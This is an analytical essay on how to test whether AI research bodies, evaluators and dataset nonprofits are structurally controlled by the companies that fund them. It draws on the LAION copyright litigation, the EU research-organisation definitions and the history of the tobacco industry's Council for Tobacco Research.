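# Testing whether nominally independent AI research bodies are structurally controlled by industry

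## What structural control means and how an indicator can be tested

Many organisations study artificial intelligence without building it. University groups publish papers about AI models and the platforms that use them. Nonprofits do research under charitable status, and think tanks turn research into policy advice. Benchmark makers write and run the standard tests that developers use to compare their models. Third-party evaluators, a newer kind of organisation, test a company's models for dangerous capabilities and other risks, sometimes before release. These bodies generally describe themselves as independent of the companies whose products they study, but many take money, staff, data or computing power from them. It can be hard to tell whether that support is ordinary collaboration or gives a company control over the research.

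The ties have practical causes. Research on natural language processing (NLP) often needs more data and computing power than a university lab has, and Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, see that shortage as a reason for collaboration with industry. Evaluators also need logs, internal data and access to the model itself, all of which the developer holds. As a result, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public gets to read. Many assessor organisations are also small, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes.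 An evaluator that refused every tie could not test an unreleased model, so a tie alone is weak evidence of control.

### Control, influence and bias

Structural control means a standing arrangement that lets a company determine what a research body studies, concludes or publishes, whether or not the company ever uses that power. The clearest case is a technology company's own scientists, who generally work under broad non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*). A university group whose contract gave a sponsor the same right of approval would be under the same control, even if the sponsor had approved every paper so far.

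Influence is any effect short of structural control. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Coca-Cola, which has paid for extensive research on the link between sedentary living and obesity. Even if the research is sound and the scientists are free to report what they find, the money draws attention away from sugar.

Bias is a tilt in the results themselves, and it can arise without anyone being pressured. Suppose a company funds only scientists whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. They all report their results honestly, but the extra money advances their careers, and over time the literature shifts in the company's favor. This is usually called industrial selection.

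People often take evidence for one of these as evidence for another. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have repeatedly quoted his letter as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one interested observer expected. They argue that anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest in a way that evidence could refute, then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry acted deliberately in ways that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but think over-diagnosis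 is currently the more common error.

Structural control is a lesser charge than capture. It requires only power over the research body, not intent or a change in anyone's conclusions, and a single contract clause can establish it. European copyright law uses a related concept, "decisive influence". Proof of control does not prove that the work is bad. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" where the regulation still does more good than harm, and a similar allowance seems right here, since a compromised test of a model can still reveal a real danger.

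### Five indicators and what hides them

Outsiders seldom see the contract, so they rely on indicators, observable facts that are evidence of what the contract or the working relationship allows.

Funding share is the fraction of a body's income that comes from one company, or from people whose wealth depends on that company. It is easy to calculate if the body's full accounts are available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the usual benchmark in other professions for worrying dependence on one client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that this benchmark suits AI auditing, because so few companies build the most advanced models that an auditor specialising in them would struggle to stay below it.

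Full accounts of a body's funding are hard to obtain. US nonprofits file a yearly public return, Form 990, but under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) certain information about contributors stays private, so a reader may see the total but not the donors. Money can also pass through another entity. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. Board members have contracts with the trust's legal entity rather than with Meta, but Kalkar and colleagues judge the board wholly reliant on Meta to keep the trust funded. This arrangement is public, but if a similar one were less public, a tally of direct payments would put the company's share at zero.

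Personnel overlap covers staff, board members or authors who work for the company, left it recently or own its shares. Researchers usually measure it from the affiliations listed on papers. Bosten and Kleinberg checked 58,687 NLP papers this way and found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of them, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They add that a conflict of interest does not mean anyone acted on it.

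The method also detects only what authors choose to print. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched almost 11,000 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 but could not detect researchers who held both university and company posts and listed only the university. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers thanked a company in their acknowledgements. Three papers in the whole set included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Shareholdings are even harder to detect, which matters because many experts on advanced AI own equity in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues propose barring the lead auditor from holding such equity directly and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

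Preferential access means that a company gets results, data or test questions from the research body before others do, or when others never do. An assessor can measure it by reading the agreement and comparing the dates on which the company and others got access. However, agreements between developers and evaluators are mostly bespoke and confidential, and Brundage and colleagues note that sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret. Early access can also be legitimate. The same paper recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and Kalkar and colleagues would send the company a full report and let it dispute the findings, so many bodies that industry does not control will also show this sign. Early access to a benchmark's questions is more troubling than early access to a draft report, because a developer can train a model on the questions.

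Compute dependence is reliance on computing power, usage credits or models that a company supplies and can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable rule, which counts resources as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls them for the funded period and the provider cannot take them back at will. Philanthropic grants meet this rule, and provider credits count as partial control. By this rule, Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for its computing from a foundation grant, had more control over its computing than Lelapa AI in South Africa, which used free Microsoft cloud credits. Both kept control of their benchmarks' design.

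Computing credits are easy to overlook because, under the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, US nonprofits report donated property as contributions but not donated services. A nonprofit that treats free computing time as a service will therefore show none of it as income. Anyone who tests a closed model depends on its developer for access, so nearly all third-party evaluators will have this form of dependence, and it cannot distinguish controlled bodies from independent ones.

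A fifth candidate is publication control, the company's power to approve, delay, edit or block what a body publishes. A full veto is an instance of structural control more than a sign of it. Adan and colleagues concede a similar overlap in their own framework, where the link between owning the infrastructure and being independent is partly true by definition. Publication control is most useful as an indicator in partial cases, such as a right to remove trade secrets or delay a report for some weeks, where it is unclear how far the company's power extends.

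The evidence for it is again in the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators working inside AI companies, proposes that the parties agree on access rights before a review starts and that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. Publishing such terms would make most of the five indicators easier to assess. The terms will matter soon because Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over publishing.

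Public records can miss many industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had ties to a platform company recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure, while only 20% showed any tie in print. It also compared the CVs of academics who had edited such papers with published funding statements and award lists. These public records revealed 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor. The sample was small, with a margin of 5% to 25%, but even at 25%, a lack of industry ties in the public record is weak evidence that a research body has none.

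### Checking an indicator against what the body did

An indicator is reliable only if it is common among controlled bodies and rare among independent ones. Someone who studies only known scandals will find company money in nearly all of them, but won't learn how many bodies took the same money and still published what they liked.

Counting both groups requires a way to sort bodies without using the indicator itself. The natural check is to see what happened when the research threatened the company.

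- **Suppressed or altered findings** are the most direct evidence, and usually surface only through leaks or lawsuits, as the tobacco industry's internal documents did. Four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents in support of their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children and deleted evidence. Meta answered that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.
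- **Dismissed critics** are easier to observe, though the reasons are often in dispute. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired, on their account, after Gebru refused to retract work on the problems of large language models.
- **A narrowed agenda** shows up only across many papers. In the 295 social media papers, company ties were over-represented in work on users who share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave the cause open: the ties may have shifted what scientists study, or companies may have picked scientists who already studied it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise reports that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another, and raises the possibility of control over topics without establishing it.
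- **Adverse findings published freely** count against control, provided the finding could hurt the company and the company had a chance to stop it.

The check cannot detect control that a company has had no reason to use. If a body has never produced a finding the company disliked, its record will look clean whether or not the company controls it. Such a body belongs under "unknown", because counting it as free of control would make every indicator look less accurate than it is.

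### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, companies control 20 of 100 research bodies. They provide a large share of the funding for 16 of the 20 controlled bodies and 24 of the 80 independent ones. An accusation based on funding alone would therefore be right in 16 of 40 cases, or 40% of the time, even though this test would identify four-fifths of the controlled bodies. Companies get early access to results at 14 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so an accusation based on early access alone would be right 47% of the time.

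A stricter rule flags a body only if it shows both signs. Assume the signs are independent within each group, so that a free body with a large funding share is no more likely than any other free body to grant early access, and the same holds among controlled bodies. The rule is then expected to flag 20 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 11.2 controlled bodies and 80 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.8 free ones, so 70% of the 16 flagged bodies are controlled. False accusations drop from 24 to about 5, but the rule catches only 56% of controlled bodies, and misses rise from 4 to about 9.

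| Rule | Controlled bodies flagged (of 20) | Free bodies flagged (of 80) | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large funding share | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Early access | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| Both, independent within each group | 11.2 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Both, where early access occurs only alongside a large funding share | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| Either one, independent within each group | 18.8 | 35.2 | 35% |

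The jump to 70% assumes that the two signs are independent, which is doubtful for the real signs. A company that pays most of a body's budget is well placed to ask for early results. At the extreme, every body that grants early access also has the large funding share. Requiring both signs then flags the same bodies as early access alone, and the figure stays at 47%. Real cases probably fall between this extreme and full independence. Ties to companies do seem to be concentrated in the same people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that a tenth of the researchers who wrote the social media papers accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

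The result also depends on how common control is. If companies controlled 5 bodies in 100 instead of 20, the same two independent signs would be right only a third of the time. Nobody has a good estimate of the true proportion in AI research. Either sign is enough reason to ask for a body's contracts, since asking an uncontrolled body does little harm and requiring only one sign misses hardly any controlled ones. Both signs together are not enough for a public accusation, because even on the invented figures they would be wrong about three times in ten.

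## LAION and the legal test for a research organisation

European copyright law has a rule that is similar to the two-sign rule in the invented example. A research organisation may copy protected works for automated analysis without permission, but it loses this right if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. A Hamburg court issued Europe's first judgment on the copyright exceptions for such copying in September 2024, according to the Dutch case note *Kneschke/LAION* (2025). The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes free datasets for training AI models.

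LAION had several ties that outsiders treat as signs of control. Two of its members worked for an AI company, and a company had supplied it with computing power. In a chat, a co-founder seemed willing to give another company early data after a $5,000 payment. LAION won the case and the appeal, and the dispute is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### Who may copy works for research

Text and data mining means using software to extract information, such as patterns or correlations, from digital material. Copyright does not protect bare facts, but the software usually has to copy a work to analyse it, and copying normally requires permission. EU law already had some exceptions for research, but member states could choose whether to adopt them, and a publisher's licence could forbid mining even by a university that had paid for access. *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (European Parliament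 and Council, 2019) added two mining exceptions that every member state must adopt.

Article 4 of the Directive is open to everyone, including companies, but copyright owners can opt out of it. Article 3 is open only to research organisations and to cultural heritage institutions such as museums, and only for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out of Article 3, and any contract term that contradicts it is unenforceable. They also get no compensation because, according to recital 17, the harm to them should be minimal, since only bodies that carry out scientific research qualify.

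That reason would fail if a company could have works copied through a research body it controls. If photographers had opted out under Article 4, a developer could fund a nonprofit to copy their pictures under Article 3, then take the results. To prevent this, the definition of a research organisation excludes some bodies with ties to companies.

### Two conditions that must both hold

Article 2(1) covers universities, research institutes and any other body whose main purpose is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The body must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with "a decisive influence" over the body must not be able to get preferential access to its results.

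In Recital 12, the European Parliament and Council describe companies whose influence lets them "exercise control because of structural situations", for example as shareholders or members, and add that such control "could result in preferential access". Courts use recitals to interpret a directive, although recitals alone do not bind them.

Germany put the rule into section 60d(2) of its Copyright Act. A research organisation cannot use the exception if it cooperates with a private company that has a decisive influence on it and preferential access to its results. Both conditions must hold for the organisation to lose the exception. It keeps the exception if a company appoints most of its board but gets each dataset on the same day as everyone else, or if a company pays for an early copy but has no power over the research.

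The three wordings differ on whether the possibility of preferential access is enough to exclude a body, and this could decide a case. If a company can appoint most of the board but has never asked for early results, Recital 12 seems to exclude the body anyway, because the company's control could lead to preferential access. Under the German wording, a copyright owner might have to show that the company already has that access. The recital is closer to a test of structural control on this point.

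None of these texts defines decisive influence or sets a threshold for it, such as a share of votes or income. Recital 11 extends the exception to research in public-private partnerships and lets research organisations rely on their private partners to carry out the mining, including with the partners' technology. Receiving computing power from a company could therefore hardly be enough to exclude a body from the exception.

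### How LAION built the dataset

LAION's founders held their first meeting on 7 July 2021, and the association built the disputed dataset, LAION-5B, in the second half of that year. LAION started from an existing American collection of web addresses and image descriptions, downloaded the images, and used software to discard those that didn't match their descriptions well. The finished dataset lists 5.85 billion pairs of image links and descriptions but contains no images. Anyone can download it for free.

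A stock agency had put a watermarked preview of a photograph by Kneschke on its website, and this preview was one of the downloaded images. The agency's terms forbade the use of automated programs to access or download anything on the site. Kneschke asked for an order to stop LAION copying the photograph for training datasets, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The regional court agreed in LG Hamburg (2024) that LAION had copied the picture without consent, so LAION needed an exception. The exception for temporary copies did not apply because LAION had downloaded the files deliberately for analysis. The court also doubted that the general mining exception applied. An opt-out for online material has to be machine-readable, and the judges were inclined to think that software could understand the agency's plain-English terms. They did not decide that point because they found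 that the research exception covered the download.

Kneschke argued that LAION was not doing research, because its statutes mentioned only promoting research and commercial companies had trained products on its data. The court replied that research includes preparatory steps, such as collecting data, if they are meant to produce knowledge later. It found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, and considered it irrelevant that companies might also use it. The court also held that how an institution is organised and financed does not affect whether a particular piece of research is commercial. LAION's ties to companies could therefore matter only under the exclusion in section 60d(2).

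### The alleged ties to companies

The published judgment does not name the parties or the AI companies. The law firm summary Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* identifies the two parties, but without the company names it is harder to tell which company had which tie to LAION. LAION admitted receiving computing power in response to a claim that one company had both financed the dataset and placed its own employees in important positions. The company that supplied the computing power therefore probably also employed the two members, though this is not certain from the text.

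| Indicator | Kneschke's claim | LAION's answer | The court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding share | A company's founder had said in an interview that it financed the dataset | It had received no money from that company | The claim of influence lacked substance |
| Personnel overlap | A co-founder and another member worked for one AI company | Its members were volunteers who had to earn a living elsewhere | Two such jobs did not prove decisive influence |
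| Compute dependence | Part of the claim about financing | A company had supplied computing power in the founding phase, and so had another organisation | No separate discussion |
| Preferential access | A co-founder was willing to give another company early data after it paid $5,000 | It did not dispute the chat log itself | Left open, because that company had no decisive influence |

The co-founder was the company's head of machine learning operations, and the other member was a research scientist there. The judgment does not record how many members and board seats LAION had, or whether the company told its staff how to vote. An outsider would also need these facts to judge whether the company could direct LAION. LAION noted that neither the company nor any of its legal representatives was a member. That addresses the example of membership in recital 12, but it does not rule out influence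 through employees who are members in their own names.

The claim about money and LAION's denial may both be true. A founder whose company had supplied computing power might well say that the company financed the dataset, while LAION could truthfully say it had received no cash. The judgment does not give the value of the computing power or the terms on which the supplier could withdraw it. It does record LAION's statement that a second organisation also supplied some, which would have made LAION less dependent on either supplier.

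The chat came closest to direct evidence. According to Kneschke, on 28 September 2021 the co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because a company had provided $5,000, and said the company should get the data even if LAION could not yet release them publicly. LAION was then less than three months old. The judgment does not give LAION's total income, so it does not show what share the $5,000 represented. The chat also concerned an earlier, smaller dataset.

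LG Hamburg left open whether the chat meant what Kneschke said it did, and whether willingness to give early access would count as preferential access. Kneschke had not said whether the company ever received the data early. The court did not need to decide either question because nothing showed that the company had decisive influence over LAION.

### Why signs at different companies did not add up

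The exclusion in section 60d(2) applies only if the same company has both influence over the research organisation and preferential access to its results. Kneschke's evidence pointed to influence by one company and early access by another. The first employed two LAION members, but he alleged only that it had trained a product on the dataset, not that it had preferential access. The second, which had paid $5,000, had allegedly been offered early data, but he had shown no staff ties between it and LAION.

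This requirement reduces the risk of mistaking an uncontrolled body for a controlled one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled body works with five companies. Each has a 20% chance of employing some of the body's members and, independently, a 20% chance of getting early access to the body's data. The chance that at least one company employs members is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance that at least one gets early access is the same. An accuser who combines signs from different companies would find both in 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, of such bodies. Both signs appear at the same company in only 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Combining signs from different companies becomes more misleading as a body gains partners, even though having several partners may make the body less dependent on any one of them.

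Requiring both control and preferential access also fits the purpose of the exclusion. A company gains little from a body's right to copy if it controls the body but gets nothing from it ahead of others, while one that gets early data without any power over the body looks more like a customer.

However, companies in the same industry often want the same thing. Any developer of image generators could use a free dataset of 5.85 billion labelled links, and a company that needed one could help fund it and download the result without needing control over the researchers or preferential access. The exclusion does not cover this kind of influence. That may be acceptable in copyright law, where free publication also benefits university researchers and small competitors, but it means a body can pass the legal test while industry money shapes its choice of projects.

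### The burden of proof

LG Hamburg held that Kneschke had to state and prove the facts behind the exclusion. The judges based this on the German wording, which puts the exclusion in a separate sentence after the definition of a research organisation. The Directive instead makes the lack of preferential access for a controlling company part of the definition. A court that started from the Directive could reasonably ask the organisation to show that it met the whole definition.

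The burden of proof mattered because Kneschke had little evidence on control. He relied on an interview, two people's job titles and a chat log, which he submitted on 3 July 2024, eight days before the hearing. Contracts, accounts and membership records would have been much better evidence of who could direct LAION, but LAION and its partners held them. Kneschke had at first also requested information about how far LAION had used his photograph, but that request did not cover LAION's finances or agreements, and the parties agreed at the hearing that it was settled.

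The 2024 judgment is therefore weak evidence that LAION was free of company control. The court found that Kneschke had not shown decisive influence and that it was not otherwise apparent. It did not examine LAION's contracts and find that companies lacked such influence. LAION's free publication of the dataset adds only a little evidence of independence. It meant that no company had lasting exclusive access to the dataset, but a company may still have seen earlier data before others did. A free dataset is also unlikely to embarrass a company that wants to train on it. Because the record contains no occasion on which LAION's work threatened a supporter, LAION should be classed as "unknown" for structural control.

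### The appeal and the Federal Court of Justice

On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court rejected Kneschke's appeal but allowed him to take the case further. Its press release gives two separate grounds (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The research exception applied, as the lower court had held. The general mining exception also applied, because the stock agency's opt-out was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture.

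The disagreement about the opt-out depended on what software could do in 2021. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a law firm's summary of the appeal judgment, explains that software had to be able to interpret the terms and act on them, not merely read in the text. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this at the time. The appeal judges noted that companies released generative AI systems with such abilities only at the end of 2022.

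According to the press release, it made no difference that commercial companies could also use the dataset, because no private company had decisive influence over LAION. This is firmer than the lower court's statement, but the release gives no reasons for it. The Federal Court's own summary of the appeal judgment, which the picture industry body CEPIC published in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), emphasises a different reason. LAION takes an open-source approach, so its results are available to everyone, including companies. Open publication is a good answer to the charge that a company gets lasting preferential access, but it does not show who controls the research.

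Kneschke confirmed in December 2025 that he was appealing to Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates*). The court heard the case, I ZR 281/25, on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether it was justified. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description was not data mining, because data mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

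The German copyright rules at issue implement an EU directive, so the judges must refer open questions about the directive's meaning to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Koch mentioned this duty, but the court did not say at the hearing whether it would refer the case. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to do so, with research exemptions among the issues. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. That decision may be a referral, in which case the German judges would rule on Kneschke's claim only after the CJEU had answered.

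Either court could define decisive influence but may not need to. If the general mining exception covers LAION's download, LAION wins whether or not it is a research organisation. The arguments AFP reported from the hearing were about mining, not control. The Federal Court's announcement also omits the exclusion from its excerpts of the relevant law, although it quotes the part of section 60d that defines research organisations. The omission is only a small hint about the judges' priorities, but this case can't be relied on to produce a European test of company control.

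### The opposite burden in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 also uses the copyright Directive's definition of a research organisation. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Academics had often needed a platform's agreement to get such data, as in Meta's 2020 election studies. To qualify under Article 40(8), researchers must belong to such an organisation, show that they are independent from commercial interests, disclose the research's funding in their application and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

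A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides whether researchers qualify. The decision belongs to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, but researchers can apply through the one in their own country, which makes an initial assessment. Approval covers the specific project in the application. Article 40(8) sets no maximum share of company funding, so the coordinator has to judge independence from the application and the disclosed funding. The coordinator can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a tip, and can end a researcher's access if the investigation shows that the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

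These rules would have treated LAION's ties quite differently, because they require the researchers themselves to be independent and do not require proof that any company has preferential access. A head of machine learning operations at an AI company who applied for platform data would have to explain why that job was compatible with independence, whereas in the copyright case Kneschke had to explain why the same job amounted to decisive influence. An anonymous $5,000 contribution to the research would also have been a problem, because the application would have had to disclose it.

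The disclosure rule concerns the funding of the research, which on a narrow reading leaves out a company's gift to the applicant's university or department. Article 40(12) has a simpler procedure for public platform data, and researchers using it generally apply to the platform itself. They still have to be independent from commercial interests and disclose their funding, but the company they want to study is the first to judge whether they meet those conditions.

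### How narrow the exclusion should be

The best argument for a narrow exclusion in copyright law is the harm done by wrongly excluding a body. A researcher whom a coordinator turns down loses time but can apply again with better evidence. A body that loses the copyright exception has already copied the works, and may have infringed copyright in every work for which it had no other permission or exception. For a dataset on LAION's scale, that could mean billions of images. A body also needs to know whether copying is legal before it starts, which would be hard under a vague test such as "too close to industry".

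Bosten and Kleinberg found that industry ties are common in NLP research. If two members with industry jobs were enough to disqualify a body like LAION, a large share of university AI groups could also lose the exception, including groups that no company controls. The European Parliament and Council plainly did not intend that, since recital 11 refers to a policy of encouraging universities to work with the private sector.

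The objection to a narrow test is that it works only if somebody can see the evidence. A company with power over a research body is likely to hold it through a contract, a board appointment or an understanding between a few people. An outsider such as Kneschke will usually find only weaker evidence, such as job titles and public remarks, and lose for that reason. Companies could also deliberately split the two conditions, with one holding the votes and a related company getting the early data. A court could treat the related companies as one, but only if it knew of the relationship.

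This objection is a strong argument about disclosure, but it does not show that two staff ties should be enough to exclude a body. German courts already have a way to divide the task of setting out the facts when one side holds them, and the appeal court used it in this case for the opt-out. As CMS explains, LAION had the burden of proving that no valid opt-out existed, but Kneschke first had to say what the agency's terms were and, where necessary, why they were machine-readable. A court could apply the same approach to control, with the roles reversed. The copyright owner would still have to prove decisive influence and preferential access, but once the owner had produced a concrete sign of either, the research body would have to explain the arrangement behind it.

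The $5,000 chat would have been a good occasion to require LAION to say whether the company had received the data early, what the payment was for and whether any agreement came with it. LAION knew the answers, but the court had no need to ask because it had already found no sign of decisive influence. If it had asked, LAION might have cleared itself in a few pages, or Kneschke might have learned enough to prove his claim.

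## The tobacco industry's research council and the measured effect of sponsorship

Kneschke never saw LAION's contracts or accounts. Lawsuits and leaks eventually made public millions of pages of such papers from the US tobacco industry. Many concern the Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette companies funded from 1954 to the late 1990s. Researchers can use these papers to compare what an outsider could have seen with what the companies were doing.

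### A research body with a respected board

By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. The heads of the biggest US tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science and use it to create doubt, rather than shun it. In January 1954 seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses and growers' groups founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They announced it in hundreds of newspapers and promised to support research into smoking and health. Ten years later they renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research.

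The fullest account of how the council worked comes from *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* (McAllister, 2005). McAllister, its last scientific director, testified for the tobacco companies while he was still a paid consultant to the council. These ties are a reason to discount his praise for it somewhat, but not his admissions.

The council had no laboratories and gave grants to scientists at universities and hospitals. A Scientific Advisory Board of outside researchers discussed each application and scored it by secret ballot, and the scientific director mostly followed the ranking. Apart from any link through the council itself, none of the 43 people who served on the board had been employed by a tobacco company. In 1998 a third of its members belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. The council made 1,335 grants and spent about $317 million on this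 programme and related research. The work led to at least 6,400 publications, and seven grantees won Nobel Prizes.

The tobacco companies held the positions above the council's scientists. They funded the council in proportion to their cigarette sales, and their representatives sat on the board of directors that set its budget. Until 1991, every chairman was a retired tobacco executive.

### How the companies kept control

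The founders chose the first advisory board, and that board picked Clarence Cook Little as scientific director. Little was a distinguished cancer researcher and one of the first to identify genetics as a possible factor in the disease. His focus on heredity as a cause of cancer, however sincere, suited companies that wanted researchers to keep looking for causes other than cigarettes.

The council would not fund research on cigarette design or on whether some brands were more harmful than others. McAllister understood that antitrust law stopped competitors from doing such work together. That may be right, but the rule kept a body set up to study tobacco and health from studying which cigarettes did the most damage. Much of the council's prize-winning work was on basic biology, such as how cells tag damaged proteins for destruction. Research like this can explain how a cell becomes cancerous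 without showing whether smoking was the cause. The council did not avoid that question entirely, since it also paid for experiments in which animals inhaled smoke.

In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging objective research, according to the passage reproduced on the wiki SourceWatch. This strategy helps explain why good science could serve the companies, since the council's results did not have to be false as long as the question of whether smoking was harmful still looked open.

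The clearest evidence of control concerns the "special projects", which the council funded from 1966 to 1990. There were 120 of them, worth about $18 million, and the advisory board reviewed none. McAllister read out a handwritten procedure by a former president of the council:

1. Somebody, whom the note calls only "X", described a project and its cost to the council, and the scientific director appraised it.
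2. X obtained approval from the general counsel, or chief lawyers, of the companies taking part.
3. X then arranged for the scientist to apply.
4. The council sent the scientist a letter of approval.
5. The companies paid for the project separately from the grant budget.

In the ordinary programme, scientists applied for money to pursue their own ideas, but here the formal application came after the companies' lawyers had agreed to pay. Yet in December 1965, according to the advisory board's minutes, the scientific director had told members that special projects would begin "at the discretion of the scientific staff".

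*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined documents from Brown & Williamson, British American Tobacco and other tobacco interests. It concluded that lawyers had helped choose the industry's outside research projects and that scientific merit had played little role. The companies used the results for publicity and, sometimes secretly, to influence policymakers.

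Lawyers also wanted professors as witnesses. A jury or congressional committee would probably trust a professor with published results over a cigarette company's employee, and the professor could say that the cause of lung cancer was still uncertain. In its proposed findings against the companies, the US Department of Justice (2003) put special research projects and "witness development" under one heading. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) likewise grouped them with lawyer-run research accounts, as joint research directed by executives and lawyers. In a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that lawyers told scientists what research to do and not to do, vetted their papers, and found "friendly" witnesses and supported them with grants.

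The companies disputed this, arguing in the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that they had kept their promises about research. After the judgment, Philip Morris told the Los Angeles Times that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling (*Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). An appeal court upheld the judgment in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (US Department of Justice, *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*).

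The companies' lawyers could stop any of the special projects, so structural control of those projects is hard to deny. It is less clear for the grant programme. The companies chose the first board, set the budget and ruled out some topics. In 1978 the directors also authorised the council's lawyers to check that projects were within its legal limits, and for several years those lawyers reviewed some applications. McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies. But scientists ranked the grants, and there is much less evidence that anyone told grantees what to find.

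McAllister's testimony even covers publications that showed links to disease or addiction. Freely published adverse findings are normally evidence against industry control. The council's case shows a weakness in this test, because a company can leave most grantees alone and still decide which questions they may study, or keep a smaller programme for itself. The council's special projects took only about 5% of its research spending.

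### What an outsider could have seen

Researchers published the first studies of the tobacco industry's internal documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. For the previous four decades, outsiders had to rely on other evidence.

| Indicator | Visible at the time | Hard or impossible to see |
|---|---|---|
| Funding share | Tobacco companies paid for the whole budget | Their lawyers approved some projects one by one |
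| Personnel overlap | Company representatives were directors and retired executives were chairmen, but no tobacco employees sat on the advisory board | Company lawyers had a role in choosing research |
| Preferential access | No obvious sign | Lawyers vetted some papers before publication |
| Publication control | The council promised grantees scientific freedom and listed thousands of papers | How far that promise held outside the grant programme |
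| Compute dependence | No close equivalent, though grantees had to renew their funding each year | |

The council reported its spending on special projects in its yearly tax returns, and more than 100 articles and presentations credited the projects, but the council left them out of its annual reports and press releases. Readers could not tell from the words "special project" in a credit line that lawyers had approved the money. McAllister, who joined the staff in 1983, could not recall learning about any specific special project during the 1980s. The projects received wide publicity in 1992 through a judge's opinion, two years after the last payment.

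The advisory board's clean personnel record was also weaker evidence of independence than it appeared. Robert Hockett, the council's associate scientific director from 1954, had never worked for a tobacco company, but he had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry had set up the foundation to fund research that supported its position. A count of tobacco jobs would have missed Hockett's work there, though that work does not show that he manipulated anything at the council.

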